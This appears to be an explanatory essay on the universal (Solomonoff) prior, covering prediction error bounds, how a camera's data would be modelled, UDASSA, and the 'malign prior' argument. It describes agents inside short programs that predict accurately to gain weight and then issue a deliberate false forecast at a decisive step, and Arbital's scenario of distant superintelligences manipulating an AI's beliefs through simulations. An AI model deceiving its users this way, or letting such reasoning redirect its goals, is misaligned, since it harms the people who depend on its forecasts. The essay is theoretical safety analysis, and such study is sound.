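An error made with greater confidence uses up more of the allowance, as the following figures show for a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits.

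| Rival's weight relative to the truth | Probability given to the true bit | Log loss | Number of such errors within 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 1,000 times | about 0.1% | 10 bits | 100 |
| 1 million times | about 0.0001% | 20 bits | 50 |
| 1 billion times | about 0.0000001% | 30 bits | 33 |

Not every rival program can reach these odds. Adding an exception at step t to the true program makes it longer by roughly the number of bits needed to specify t, and so gives it less weight. To have a million times the weight of the true program, a rival must be 20 bits shorter and still reproduce all the data before t. This can happen when the true program itself contains the exception. In the toy example, if program C is true (six 0s, then 1s forever), program A has 64 times its weight, and the predictor loses about 6 bits at the seventh step. Whether such rivals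 exist for realistic data depends on the shortest programs for those data, which the accuracy theorems don't cover.

Hutter acknowledges that the bounds do not guarantee an accurate prediction of the next observation after a fixed number of observations. The only single-step bound he could derive for the universal prior is weak. At step n of a sequence with a k-bit program, the probability of the wrong bit is at most 2^(2k - K(n)), up to a constant factor. For k = 1,000, this is below 1 only if K(n), the number of bits needed to describe n, exceeds 2,000, and such an n has nearly 600 digits. No one could observe that many steps, so in practice the bound does not rule out an error at any particular step.

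Hutter gives a more precise estimate for a sequence of 1s. After n of them, the probability of a 0 is roughly 2^(-K(n)), so the predictor gives a change higher probability when n has a short description. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but notes that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. If we don't know exactly when the sequence began, averaging over the possible starting points smooths out these jumps in probability.

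Narrower sets of hypotheses allow stronger guarantees about when errors occur. If every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, the expected error at toss n falls roughly in proportion to k/n. No hypothesis in that set can agree with the truth for a million tosses and then depart from it. The universal prior has no such guarantee because its hypotheses include every computable way of changing predictions partway through a sequence.

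Another approach bounds only future errors, given the data so far. Chernov and Hutter (2005), in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider a stream that repeats one picture with a complexity of about 6.3 million bits. The original bound permits millions of errors, although any reasonable predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Their bound replaces the complexity of the source with its complexity given the data so far, plus a term for specifying the current step. Once the predictor has seen the picture, very little remains to be learned, so the bound on future errors becomes small.

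This is an improvement, but it doesn't rule out the error at step t, because that error adds only about 1 to the total and the constant in the bound can easily be larger. An observer also can't work out how much more error the bound allows, since that requires knowing the true source and computing a Kolmogorov complexity. The errors eventually become small and stay small, but an observer can't tell from any finite record that this point has passed.

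### What an error costs

All these bounds treat an error of a given size the same way at every step, whatever decision depends on it. Hutter also proves a bound for someone who uses the forecasts to make decisions. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and compare the expected total with that of a person who knows the true probabilities:

√(loss using the universal predictor) - √(loss using the true probabilities) ≤ √(2 × ln(1/w))

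For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, the right-hand side is about 37. If the informed person would lose a million units over a long series of decisions, someone using the universal predictor would lose at most about 1,076,000. If the informed person would lose nothing, the predictor's user would lose at most 1,386. This is a strong guarantee for a long run of small bets.

A loss of 1 is the largest loss possible at any step. The cap of 1,386 units therefore means $1,386 if the worst outcome of a decision is a lost dollar, but 1,386 fatal accidents if the worst outcome is a fatal accident. *Low stakes alignment* uses this type of guarantee only where each decision has low stakes. It argues that a learning system may perform badly for a while when its inputs change, but that the total loss during the adjustment is small if the system keeps retraining.

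Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. For cases where some mistakes are not, they define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. A single zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other payoffs are. The learner may also ask a limited number of questions of a mentor, which the universal predictor doesn't have.

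If a rival program makes errors only by accident, they have no particular tendency to fall where they would do the most harm. The danger is greater if the program contains agents who want to influence decisions in the world that uses the forecasts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that such agents would have an incentive to change the predictions, and one error at a decisive step would help them more than many errors elsewhere.

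## What would the prior make of data from a camera?

In 2016 Christiano described a test case for the universal prior. An AI collects a long sequence of bits from a camera, conditions the prior on them, ignoring how much computation this takes, and uses the forecasts to make economically significant decisions. For example, the camera might film a port, and its owner might trade on forecasts of which ships will arrive. Christiano expected the forecasts to be very strange. He later called his original account "pretty unclear" in a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The account is easier to follow if we start with the least strange program that fits the data.

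The direct hypothesis is the program that computes our universe from the beginning and prints the bits that the camera records. The prior penalises a program only for its length, not for its running time or memory, so it can favour a program that computes a whole universe just to predict a picture of a port. A program that modelled the port itself would need separate code for tides, clouds, cranes and shipping companies, whereas the laws of physics produce all of these from one set of rules.

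### The laws and the starting point

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, worked out what such a program has to specify: the initial conditions, the laws by which the universe evolves, the observer's location, the random noise, and what the observer is able to perceive. He used a video camera as his observer to avoid disputes about human minds. In his formal version, one program, q, prints the entire history of a universe, coded as a kind of three-dimensional film. A second program, s, reads the film and prints what the camera records. Among all the pairs that reproduce the recording so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest value of

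length of q + length of s

The universal prior gives weight to every pair of programs in which the first computes a universe and the second, the output rule, selects which features of that universe to print. Each pair's weight is roughly 2^(-L), where L is the combined length of the two programs in bits.

Hutter guessed the length of q by imagining someone writing out known physics. The standard model of particle physics, gravity and about 20 measured constants would fill one page. Definitions of the symbols would fill another, and the underlying mathematics a third. A working program would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). Two greyscale photographs of 100 by 100 pixels take up the same space. The shortest program might be a tenth as long. Hutter calls these figures a rule of thumb and warns that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand.

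Initial conditions may add very little to the program's length. If the universe began in a nearly uniform state, a short description is enough, because random events can produce the irregularities that grew into galaxies. But if the irregularities were there from the start and had no pattern, the program must specify the ones that affect the camera.

A larger universe doesn't need longer laws. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit in two sentences, yet suitable patterns can carry out any computation. The laws of our universe are more complicated, but their length is also fixed, however many stars form.

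### Picking out the camera

The program needs bits to specify which place in the computed universe supplies the data, and in what encoding. Hutter estimates part of this number by assigning numbers to objects. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed and the program sorts them by age, it takes 75 bits to specify the Sun. It takes 3 more to specify Earth among eight planets, and 33 more to specify one person among seven billion. Specifying one camera among ten billion, instead of a person, would also take about 33 bits, so the total would be about 111 bits in either case.

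These numbers are useful only if the program already defines a star, a planet and a camera, and the laws of physics don't include those definitions. Coordinates avoid the need for them but take more bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 14 billion years. Specifying one cubic millimetre and one millisecond within it takes roughly 370 bits. The whole universe may be far larger, and each doubling of the volume adds another bit.

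A cleverer formulation could shorten the description of the laws, but not the descriptions of most locations. There are 2^370 possible locations, and any code can give short descriptions to only a small fraction of them. The origin of the coordinate system and a few other points have short descriptions, but a camera at a port is unlikely to be at any of them.

The output rule must also keep track of the camera. Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so a fixed point that starts inside the camera would soon be in empty space. If the rule starts from the light that reaches the lens, it has to describe the optics, the sensor's response, the order of the pixels and the file format. The rule is probably shorter if it reads the memory chip after the electronics have stored the picture as electric charges, because the computed universe contains the camera and so already includes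 these steps. It still has to specify which charges count as a 1 and in what order to read them. Christiano points out that a recording like this is not a natural object from the perspective of fundamental physics.

A program needs bits to specify where a recording is in its output, however much it computes. Hutter's example is the sequence 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, which lists every binary number in order. A very short program prints it, and every possible recording appears in it somewhere. But finding a particular recording takes about as many bits as the recording contains, so the program predicts nothing. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls this lack of predictive power a fatal flaw of theories with very many universes, and adopts Hutter's remedy of adding the length of the location to the length of the theory.

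### Random events

Quantum theory gives only probabilities for where a photon lands or when an atom decays. The program can read the outcomes from further coin tosses on its input tape, so each outcome that shows up in the recording adds bits. The number of photons that reach a pixel fluctuates, so the last digits of its brightness are close to random. If two bits per pixel are noise, each frame of 10,000 pixels adds 20,000 bits. After eight frames, the noise has added as many bits as Hutter's higher estimate for the laws of physics.

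The number of bits this takes grows as long as the camera runs, but it barely affects the comparison between programs, because any other program that predicts the recording equally well needs them too. Events that leave no trace in the recording take no bits, since the prior adds together all the histories that produce the same recording. A program can also choose the camera's location at random. The probability of choosing the right place out of 2^370 is 2^(-370), so this is equivalent to using the same 370 bits to specify it.

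### Is a few hundred bits a lot?

Hutter calls the location penalties "tiny", while Christiano thinks the description of the camera's data is complex enough that a better program could exist. They are comparing the penalties with different things. Hutter compares them with the gain in predictive power from a good theory. A recording may run to billions of bits, so a theory that predicts it well can save far more than the few hundred bits needed to specify the location.

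Christiano is comparing programs that predict the recording equally well and differ only in length, so a saving of 100 bits would be decisive. On Hutter's figures, shortening the laws could save even more than shortening the location, because a universe with rules as short as those of the Game of Life would save thousands of bits. Such a universe would still need some way to reproduce footage of a port.

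Adding up the lengths of the parts gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the shortest program has to divide neatly into a world and a rule for reading it. In his example, the rule treats the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates and reads whatever is there. Specifying that place would add almost nothing to the program's length, however long the coordinates are. There could be many other shortcuts of this kind, and nobody can list them all.

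### What the program does not contain

The output rule that picks out the camera could instead pick out a point inside a star or a dust cloud. Before any data arrive, many of these points have an advantage. Specifying their coordinates takes about as many bits as specifying the camera's, and a rule that prints a 1 whenever the temperature exceeds some value doesn't have to describe memory chips. There are also vastly more of these points than cameras. Carlsmith raises the same puzzle about people when he asks why he isn't a quark, or something else that is easier to specify in the language of physics than an observer.

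Once the camera has recorded some footage of a port, programs that predict readings from inside a star lose almost all their weight, because those readings would look like noise and a program that predicts noise gives the footage a negligible probability. But the predictor learns only from the bits, whereas the camera's owner also knows that somebody built the camera, connected it to a predictor and is about to act on the forecasts. The prior gives no extra weight to the hypothesis that the data come from an inhabited place or that anyone will use the predictions. Christiano's argument depends on this difference, because agents inside a rival program could take those facts into account.

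The prior also doesn't represent the predictor as a physical object in the world it predicts. It is defined for a predictor outside that world, which receives bits and returns probabilities. If the owner points the camera at the computer that makes the forecasts, the direct hypothesis simulates that computer along with everything else in the room, but nothing identifies it as the source of the forecasts. An embedded predictor, which treats itself as part of the world, would have to make that connection.

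The omission matters when a forecast changes what happens. If the owner sells shares in a shipping company because of a forecast, and the company then cancels a sailing, the recording depends on the predictor's output. Since the exact forecasts are incomputable, the prior's hypotheses may not include such a world.

The output rule also matters if somebody drops the camera into the harbour. Many rules will have printed the same bits until then, but they differ in what they print next. One keeps reading whatever charges remain on the memory chip, another prints zeros when the signal stops, and a third switches to the replacement camera. Since all of them fit the recording so far, their lengths determine the forecast. A person would probably say the answer depends on how the owner has set up the data feed, which is a fact about the predictor's own situation. Researchers disagree about whether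 it is a mistake to leave that situation out.

### The probability of being a particular observer

A proposal called UDASSA applies the same arithmetic to people's experiences. Under it, the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify it. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and the programmer Hal Finney wrote summaries of it. Christiano arrived at the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, where he credits Dai with the original.

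The usual approach uses simplicity to choose a universe, then counts the beings in it who share one's experiences. Christiano instead applies the prior directly to the experiences. He expects the shortest description of a person's experiences to consist of a universe and a pointer to that person, just as the camera's data would be described by the physical laws and the camera's location. If a universe contains two exact copies of the person, there are two pointers of about the same length, so the experiences get twice the weight, as ordinary counting would suggest.

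Counting copies doesn't work in an infinite universe, because there may be infinitely many of them and they can't all have the same positive probability. Under UDASSA the total weight stays finite, since only a limited number of copies can have short pointers and the rest get less and less weight.

One commenter objected that the proposal favours solipsism. A universe and a pointer together determine a mental state, so the mental state on its own should be at least as simple. Christiano replied that this confuses complexity with the amount of stuff described. Writing out a brain state directly takes an enormous number of bits, and the shortest program that prints it does so by specifying a universe and a pointer. The commenter answered that the pointer might be as long as the brain state, just as the address of a book in a library of all possible books is as long as the book. The commenter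 added that a smaller world might be enough, since it isn't obvious that all of quantum mechanics is implicit in the mind of Socrates. The same doubts apply to the camera, because Christiano's reply assumes that physics plus a location is the shortest description of the data, and no general method can find the shortest program.

Carlsmith's main objection is that UDASSA favours observers whose locations are simple to describe. He imagines a million identical people in identical white rooms, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Each knows the setup but not their own number. Suppose the shortest description that picks out one person is their room number in binary, on a machine where each extra symbol divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, three symbols longer than 1, so each person should think room 1 is 27 times as likely as room 10. Carlsmith sees nothing about the people that could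 justify this, since they are equally real and have the same experiences.

He illustrates the problem with a bet. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Room 2 needs one more symbol, so the odds are 75% to 25% in favour of room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 then has an expected profit of $5, so the person accepts it both times and is certain to lose $40 overall.

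Defenders can reply that an infinite universe forces everyone to give some observers less weight than others, which Carlsmith accepts as the best reason to tolerate the result. They can also say that room numbers are an oversimplified example, that the shortest description would use some other feature, and that the differences might be small. Carlsmith answers that any feature that separates a large number of people has to add bits quickly. Mild penalties would also remove one of the theory's attractions, which is that it doesn't justify confidence in a universe merely because the universe contains more people.

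Another reply is that, since nobody knows which descriptions are shortest, we could treat the people in the rooms as equally likely. Carlsmith thinks this concedes the objection, because the probabilities then come from ordinary judgement and the universal prior contributes almost nothing. Some supporters reinterpret the weights as how much they care about each observer. That avoids claiming that one person is more likely to exist than another, but it means caring 27 times as much about someone because of their room number.

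The problem also arises for physical computers. Christiano holds that a simulated mind on a computer two atoms thick has twice the weight of one on a computer one atom thick, because the output rule can point to either layer. Dai asked whether someone in the thicker computer should be indifferent between moving to the thinner one and facing a 50% chance of being switched off. The move would halve the person's weight without changing anything they could notice. Dai later abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies without first determining which observer one is.

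Anyone who uses the universal prior to predict a camera's data can't avoid UDASSA's weighting, even if they reject UDASSA as a guide to who they are. Suppose a million identical cameras have recorded identical footage in a million rooms, and the doors are about to open onto different views. The prior gives more weight to the views from rooms with shorter descriptions. Carlsmith notes that these unequal weights follow from using the prior at all, provided the shortest programs consist of a world and a rule for reading it.

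### Uncomputable devices and changing laws

One oddity of the prior that doesn't depend on observers is that it gives no weight to worlds that no program can compute, because each of its hypotheses is a program. Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* considers an alien who claims to own a device that answers questions no computer can answer. A person would give this claim a small positive probability, but the prior gives it zero. A prior built on a richer logic would have a similar problem. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, so the new prior would give zero probability to a device that reports those truths.

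Dai also asks whether the prior might still be good enough in practice, and in one important case it is. Suppose the device reports, for each program in a list, whether that program ever stops. No computer can do this for all programs. But if we know how many of the first million programs stop, we can run them all until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. That count takes only 20 bits to write down, so a short program containing it can reproduce all million correct answers. By the regret bound, the predictor's total log loss on those answers is at most about 20 bits plus a constant. The predictor can never assign any probability to the device being genuine, but it makes few mistakes in predicting the device's answers. This method doesn't work for the stronger devices in Dai's argument.

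The prior does give some weight to worlds whose laws change and, as with a run of 1s, it gives more weight to changes at times that are simple to describe. In a program that computes a universe, specifying a calendar year takes a long description, because the program would have to locate Earth and its calendar. A round number of computing steps takes a much shorter one. If the program takes one step per Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds), the universe is now between 2^202 and 2^203 steps old. It will reach 2^203 steps at an age of about 22 billion years, so a change is comparatively likely then.

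A commenter asked Christiano whether his proposal makes a coin more likely than 1 in 1,024 to land heads ten times in a row, since that sequence is simpler to describe than a mixed one. He conceded that the probability may be slightly higher, as it is in ordinary Solomonoff prediction. But a program that forces the coin to land heads must describe the ordinary world and then add an exception, which takes extra bits.

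Extra program length also limits the effect of changing laws. If it takes 30 bits to specify that an exception follows, all the programs that add an exception to the direct hypothesis in this way together have at most about a billionth of its weight. A serious rival has to match the recording in about as few bits as the direct hypothesis, or fewer. Christiano's candidates are programs that compute a simpler universe whose inhabitants produce the recording on purpose.

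## How could programs that contain agents come to dominate the predictions?

Christiano's argument, which researchers call the malign prior argument, is about agent hypotheses, programs that compute some other universe whose inhabitants deliberately shape the program's output. Christiano calls these inhabitants "consequentialists", meaning agents with preferences. He thinks that if somebody used the universal prior to make an important decision, agent hypotheses would probably hold most of the weight. The argument has six steps.

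1. Some very short programs compute rich universes. Christiano expects that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) could probably do this with only two to four internal states.
2. Agents evolve in some of these universes. They spread, and after enough time they control most of what happens there.
3. The agents work out their laws of physics and notice that a short program could compute their whole universe. They realise that their universe therefore carries weight in the universal prior, and that their own actions can change the prior's forecasts.
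4. They look for output rules they can influence. If a simple rule would read bits from a particular place, they take control of that place.
5. They work out who uses the prior for important decisions and what data those users have. They then emit matching sequences, such as the camera's recording of the port.
6. They predict the data correctly, so their program keeps its weight while others lose theirs. When a false forecast would benefit them enough, they make one.

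*Malign Prior Arguments*, an online forum's index of variations on the argument, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. Vlad Mikulik, who wrote one of the earliest, reduced the argument to a single premise. He suggested that for some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a program containing a reasoner who decides to output the string than to specify the "intended generator", the program that people would regard as the natural explanation (the direct hypothesis, in the camera example). For such a string, the reasoner's program supplies most of the prior probability. Mikulik found it very plausible that such strings exist, but doubted that most strings are like this.

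He also separated a weak version of the conclusion from a strong one. In the weak version, some false continuations have more weight than they otherwise would. Suppose a recording shows the port accurately until noon and then shows a ship that never arrived. A natural description of this recording is long because it has to cover the real history and then add the false ship. A shorter program might instead specify a reasoner with a motive to search for such recordings and produce this one. The weak version is therefore probably true, but it does little harm if the true continuation still has far more weight. Christiano needs the strong version, in which the false continuation has weight comparable to the true one, and he uses evolving civilisations to argue for it.

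### Why the shortest program might take a detour

The shortest program that predicts one universe might work by computing another, even though that seems wasteful. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains why with an invented programming language. The language is like Python, except that it ignores any letter outside quotation marks that isn't typed ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to do almost anything in the new language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put an ordinary Python program in quotes. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

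Xu then considers four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. This program might be the shortest if the other universe has much simpler laws and its inhabitants send their results to a place that is easy to specify. The inhabitants could then alter the text before passing it on.

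The Game of Life gives a rough idea of how short the program for such a universe could be. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the 6-byte version, reasoning that the agents can concentrate on users whose machines suit them. He adds 8 bytes for the starting pattern, enough to set each cell in an eight-by-eight square, and 2 bytes for an output rule that reads one cell at long intervals. He estimates a total of about 16 bytes (128 bits), with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

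The starting pattern is the least certain part of this estimate. Xu notes that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever, and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in a variant called HighLife. But intelligence requires much more than growth or copying, so neither result shows that intelligent life would evolve from a pattern that fits in such a small square. A universe with random events might not need a special starting pattern, because life could arise by chance somewhere in a large enough space.

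### What the agents would have to find out

Christiano assumes that the agents eventually understand the physics and initial state of their universe completely. They would then work out how many bits it takes to specify their universe in various models of computation, and focus mostly on the models where it takes few bits. For each of these models, they would look for the simplest ways to read bits out of their universe.

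In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron, but the program would have almost no weight because its output rule has to describe iron, the Moon and our calendar. In a grid universe that began with a single live cell, a rule that reads that cell would be much shorter. The inhabitants could take control of the cell and leave the rest of their universe alone. They could also use several places at once, or choose one at random with probabilities that match the weights of the rules that read them.

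A rule that starts reading at the beginning of time would print a great deal before any agents existed. That output wouldn't match the camera's data, so the rule must also specify a starting time. Even a very late starting time can have a short description, which gives the agents plenty of time. Alternatively, the rule could start reading after a short trigger pattern that would never occur naturally, which the agents could produce when they were ready. The direct hypothesis has to specify a starting time too, so only the difference in length between the two descriptions affects the odds. Critics doubt that the agents could ever learn enough about the output rule to use it.

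### Why they might want to influence strangers

A forecast can affect what its user does, so agents who control forecasts can gain influence in a universe they cannot otherwise reach. In an example that Xu calls contrived, people use the prior to decide which program to write and run next. The agents could steer these people towards a program that serves the agents' values, or one that recreates the agents in our universe.

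Not every civilisation has to try this. If one in 1,000 does, that adds about 10 bits to the agent hypothesis. Christiano thinks the true fraction is quite a bit higher. He gives a non-negligible probability to anything our own civilisation might plausibly have a motive to do, and he thinks this qualifies.

A similar idea appears in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an online reference page that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last edited in March 2016. It describes an AI that tries to do what its programmers want and identifies them as the cause of the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence simulates a huge number of similar AIs. If the original AI can't distinguish itself from them, it may conclude that the most likely cause of its keystrokes is the simulator, who can then decide what else is true of the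 AI's surroundings.

The page gives three conditions under which this would happen by default:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sense data, treating itself as part of the world or doing something similar.
- The AI expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in our region and to use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory takes into account that its choices are correlated with other people's accurate predictions of them.
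- False or manipulated beliefs about the AI's surroundings can change what it tries to achieve.

Arbital explains that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so an AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would be safe from this. The superintelligence never sends anything to the AI. Running the simulations could take few of the superintelligence's resources compared with everything the AI might come to control.

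In the argument on Arbital's page, the strange explanation is probable because there are many copies, whereas in the malign prior argument it is probable because a program is short. Christiano pointed out in a comment on that page that Hutter's AIXI also considers predictors that reject the simulation argument, some of which are quite simple. He thought people could debate whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but that no number of copies could push that probability arbitrarily close to certainty.

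The page credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with a less general version, in which a friendly AI would use simulations to influence an unfriendly one. Christiano replied that the problem had been clear to many people before he wrote about it.

The same question about motive arises for the universal prior. Nobody can run every program, so a real user would probably reason about the prior instead of computing it. Christiano says that the user would then be imagining the civilisation rather than simulating it on a computer. The civilisation would have a reason to act only if its actions correlated closely enough with what the user imagined. If few civilisations found that reason convincing, the agent hypotheses would lose weight accordingly.

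### The anthropic update

So far, nothing explains how an agent hypothesis could be shorter than the direct one. Both have to pick out one camera in our universe, and the agent hypothesis also has to specify another universe. A commenter on Mikulik's post objected that a program with agents needs all the information in the natural program plus the overhead of the agents.

Christiano's answer is the anthropic update, in which the agents consider only sequences that somebody predicts with the universal prior to make an important decision. The direct hypothesis uses bits to distinguish the camera from points inside stars, empty space and the contents of other memory chips. The agents ignore these because nobody makes important decisions by predicting them, so they need only enough bits to choose among the remaining sequences.

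Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable data sources and only four of them feed important decisions. Picking one source out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, but picking one out of four takes only 2, so the agents save 8 bits. If it takes 5 bits to specify the agents, their program is 3 bits shorter than the direct one and has eight times its weight. If it takes 11 bits, their program is 3 bits longer and has an eighth of the weight.

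To state this generally, let P(x) be the probability that direct hypotheses give to the data x, counting every universe and every place in it. Let 2^(-s) be the share of this probability that falls on data used for important decisions. If we rule out everything else, the probability of each remaining sequence rises by a factor of 2^s:

P(x | important use) = 2^s × P(x)

Now suppose that the agents emit sequences with these higher probabilities, and that it takes a bits to specify their universe, an output rule they control and their decision to take part. Together, the agent hypotheses give x a probability of

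2^(-a) × 2^s × P(x) = 2^(s-a) × P(x)

They therefore outweigh the direct hypothesis by a factor of 2^(s-a).

Suppose, for example, that s is 60, so only about one part in 10^18 of the direct hypotheses' probability falls on important data. If a is 40, the agent hypotheses have 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the direct hypothesis. If a is 80, the direct hypothesis has about a million times the weight of the agent hypotheses, and the agents barely affect the forecast. Nobody has measured either number, and the result depends sharply on them, since each extra bit in a halves the agents' weight relative to the direct hypothesis.

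More data wouldn't shift this ratio as long as both hypotheses predicted the data equally well. Christiano makes a stronger claim, based on averages. Let q be the true distribution of data across all important uses of the prior, and let r be any other distribution. If we draw x from q, then

average of log(q(x) ÷ r(x)) ≥ 0

so no predictor can beat q on average log loss over these uses. Agents who reproduced q would tend to gain weight relative to the other hypotheses, and at worst would keep their share. But this is an average over every place where somebody uses the prior for an important decision, so it doesn't guarantee that they gain weight at any particular camera. It also assumes that the agents can work out q accurately.

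### Could a program find the important data without agents?

The commenter also objected that if a sequence is important to predict, there should be a simple reason for its importance, and that reason should give a short way to specify the sequence without any agents. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler to specify than any other place on Earth, even though it is more important.

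A program could still search for importance directly by computing many universes, finding the people who use the universal prior, identifying their important decisions and printing the data those people have. This could save the same s bits. Christiano agrees that any serious competitor would have to make the anthropic update, but he thinks defining a user, a decision and the prior would take more code than specifying a simple universe where intelligent life works out these concepts. His critics disagree about which would be shorter.

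The argument needs only one sufficiently short program that contains agents. Xu compares it to an existence claim, because the conclusion would hold even if most universes were too complicated or had inhabitants with no interest in the prior. The successful universe only has to give a shorter program than the others that predict the data equally well, even if it isn't simple in any absolute sense.

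### How large are the savings?

The published estimates are informal, and they cover different parts of s and a.

| What the bits are for | Source | Estimate | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who try to influence the prior (a) | Christiano | Weight above 1 in a million or 1 in a billion | Under 20 or 30 |
| A universe that produces agents, with an output rule (a) | Xu | 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 | 128, with a range of 80 to 8,000 |
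| Restricting attention to important data (s) | Christiano | 1 in a quadrillion | 50 |
| Restricting attention to suitable versions of the prior (s) | Xu | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Restricting attention to important decisions among those that use the prior (s) | Xu | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Christiano's figures for a are judgements of what is plausible, based on his view that very simple machines can compute universes with life and that a fair fraction of civilisations would try to influence the prior. He says they depend on the encoding. The figures also exclude programs that never print anything interesting, so the comparison with the direct hypothesis must exclude them too. If we combine his figures, the agents save 50 bits and use fewer than 30, which puts them ahead by a factor of at least a million.

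Xu's fractions add up to 30 or 40 bits of savings, less than the 128 bits needed to specify the agents' universe and output rule. But they leave out what may be the largest saving, which comes from ignoring every place where nobody uses the prior. If our universe contained a trillion important predictions made with the prior, the agents could pick one with 40 bits instead of the roughly 370 needed to specify a place and time by coordinates, saving about 330. The trillion is arbitrary, but a much larger number would still leave a substantial saving. On these numbers, programs containing agents would dominate the predictions if the agents' universe takes 128 bits, but would fall far short if it takes 8,000, which is still within Xu's range.

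The pseudonymous writer interstice, who examined the argument in 2020, thinks the direct route to our experiences probably takes more than 10,000 bits, compared with a few hundred for the laws of physics. That would make it easier for a program containing agents to be shorter. However, the total includes the bits that select our history from the many that quantum theory allows. The agents would need many of the same bits to reproduce our data, so they wouldn't save them all.

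When people condition the prior on data for an important decision, Xu says, the data include evidence that they are using the prior, that the decision is important and which universal machine they chose. He guesses that this amounts to at least a megabyte, a much larger figure than his other one. Any surviving program would then be at least a million bytes long, and nearly all of that length could specify further details about a universe whose inhabitants would care about the decision.

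This overstates the agents' advantage, because the direct hypothesis has to account for the same data, including the noise. Xu admits that his reasoning may be backwards. The size of the data can show that there is room for a complicated program, but not that the agents' program is shorter than the direct hypothesis.

### How agents could guess the machine

One of the savings, which interstice calls the lexical update and distinguishes from the update on importance, comes from the choice of universal machine. The length of a universe's program depends on the machine, so the universe's inhabitants have much influence only over people whose version of the prior gives that universe a lot of weight. The inhabitants can therefore work out which machines make their own physics simple and concentrate on people who use those machines.

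A program that contained no agents but searched for important uses of the prior would need code specifying which machine the prior's users were using. This takes extra code even when the program runs on that same machine. Christiano observes that an interpreter for a language, written in the same language, is usually much longer than the simplest universes one can write in it.

At first, interstice suspected that this saving was illusory. Suppose our universe is simple on machine W, but we use machine V to define our prior. The agents live in a universe that is simple on V, so they would mostly want to influence other universes that are simple on V. They would have less reason to care about ours, and the bits needed to explain their interest in W might cancel the bits they saved by guessing V. Christiano replied that he still tentatively thought the update worked. He said that both kinds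 of program have to pick out our universe using V, so this requirement doesn't favour either.

In response, interstice counted the bits again, this time assuming that a short program could list the important uses of one machine's prior, given the two machines as input. With all lengths measured on V, and leaving aside the bits needed to produce agents in the first place, the totals are

search without agents: K(W) + K(V) + K(our data, given the list)

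agents: K(W) + K(our data, given the list)

The agents need K(W) bits to become interested in universes that are simple on W. They don't need K(V), because their own physics already points to V. After this calculation, interstice accepted the lexical update. If 1 in a million users chose V, the saving would be about 20 bits, the lower end of Xu's estimate. It would be smaller if V were a popular choice or if many machines suited the agents equally well.

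### When the agents stop predicting correctly

An ordinary program that predicts correctly until noon and then fails needs extra code for the exception, but a program that contains agents may not. As Xu explains, such a program specifies only a universe and an output rule, and the agents decide when to make a false forecast. That decision follows from the same laws that produced the agents.

The agents keep their influence by forecasting correctly, and they lose it at that camera if they make a confident false forecast. They would therefore save a false forecast for a decision that matters more to them than any influence they could have later. The accuracy theorems allow this because they limit the total error but not when it occurs.

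Forecasts can still be accurate when agent hypotheses hold most of the weight. Suppose these hypotheses have a million times the weight of the direct one, but programs with only 1 in 1,000 of that weight make a false forecast at some step. The predictor then gives the false bit a probability of about 0.1%. If programs with half the weight predict the same false bit, its probability is about 50%. Christiano expects some agents to keep predicting accurately forever, but he thinks most would have some agenda and eventually distort the predictions to serve it.

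Xu also speculates that agents who gained control of another universe might use it to influence the prior further. He doesn't know whether this would have a strong effect or none, because adding more universes doesn't overcome the exponential penalty on long programs.

### The civilisation on a 22-state machine

Christiano later wrote a story from the agents' point of view to make the argument more concrete, though he warned that it wasn't particularly realistic. In the story, a civilisation survives for an extremely long time, spreads through its universe and completes its theory of fundamental physics. It discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states describes the universe's physics exactly.

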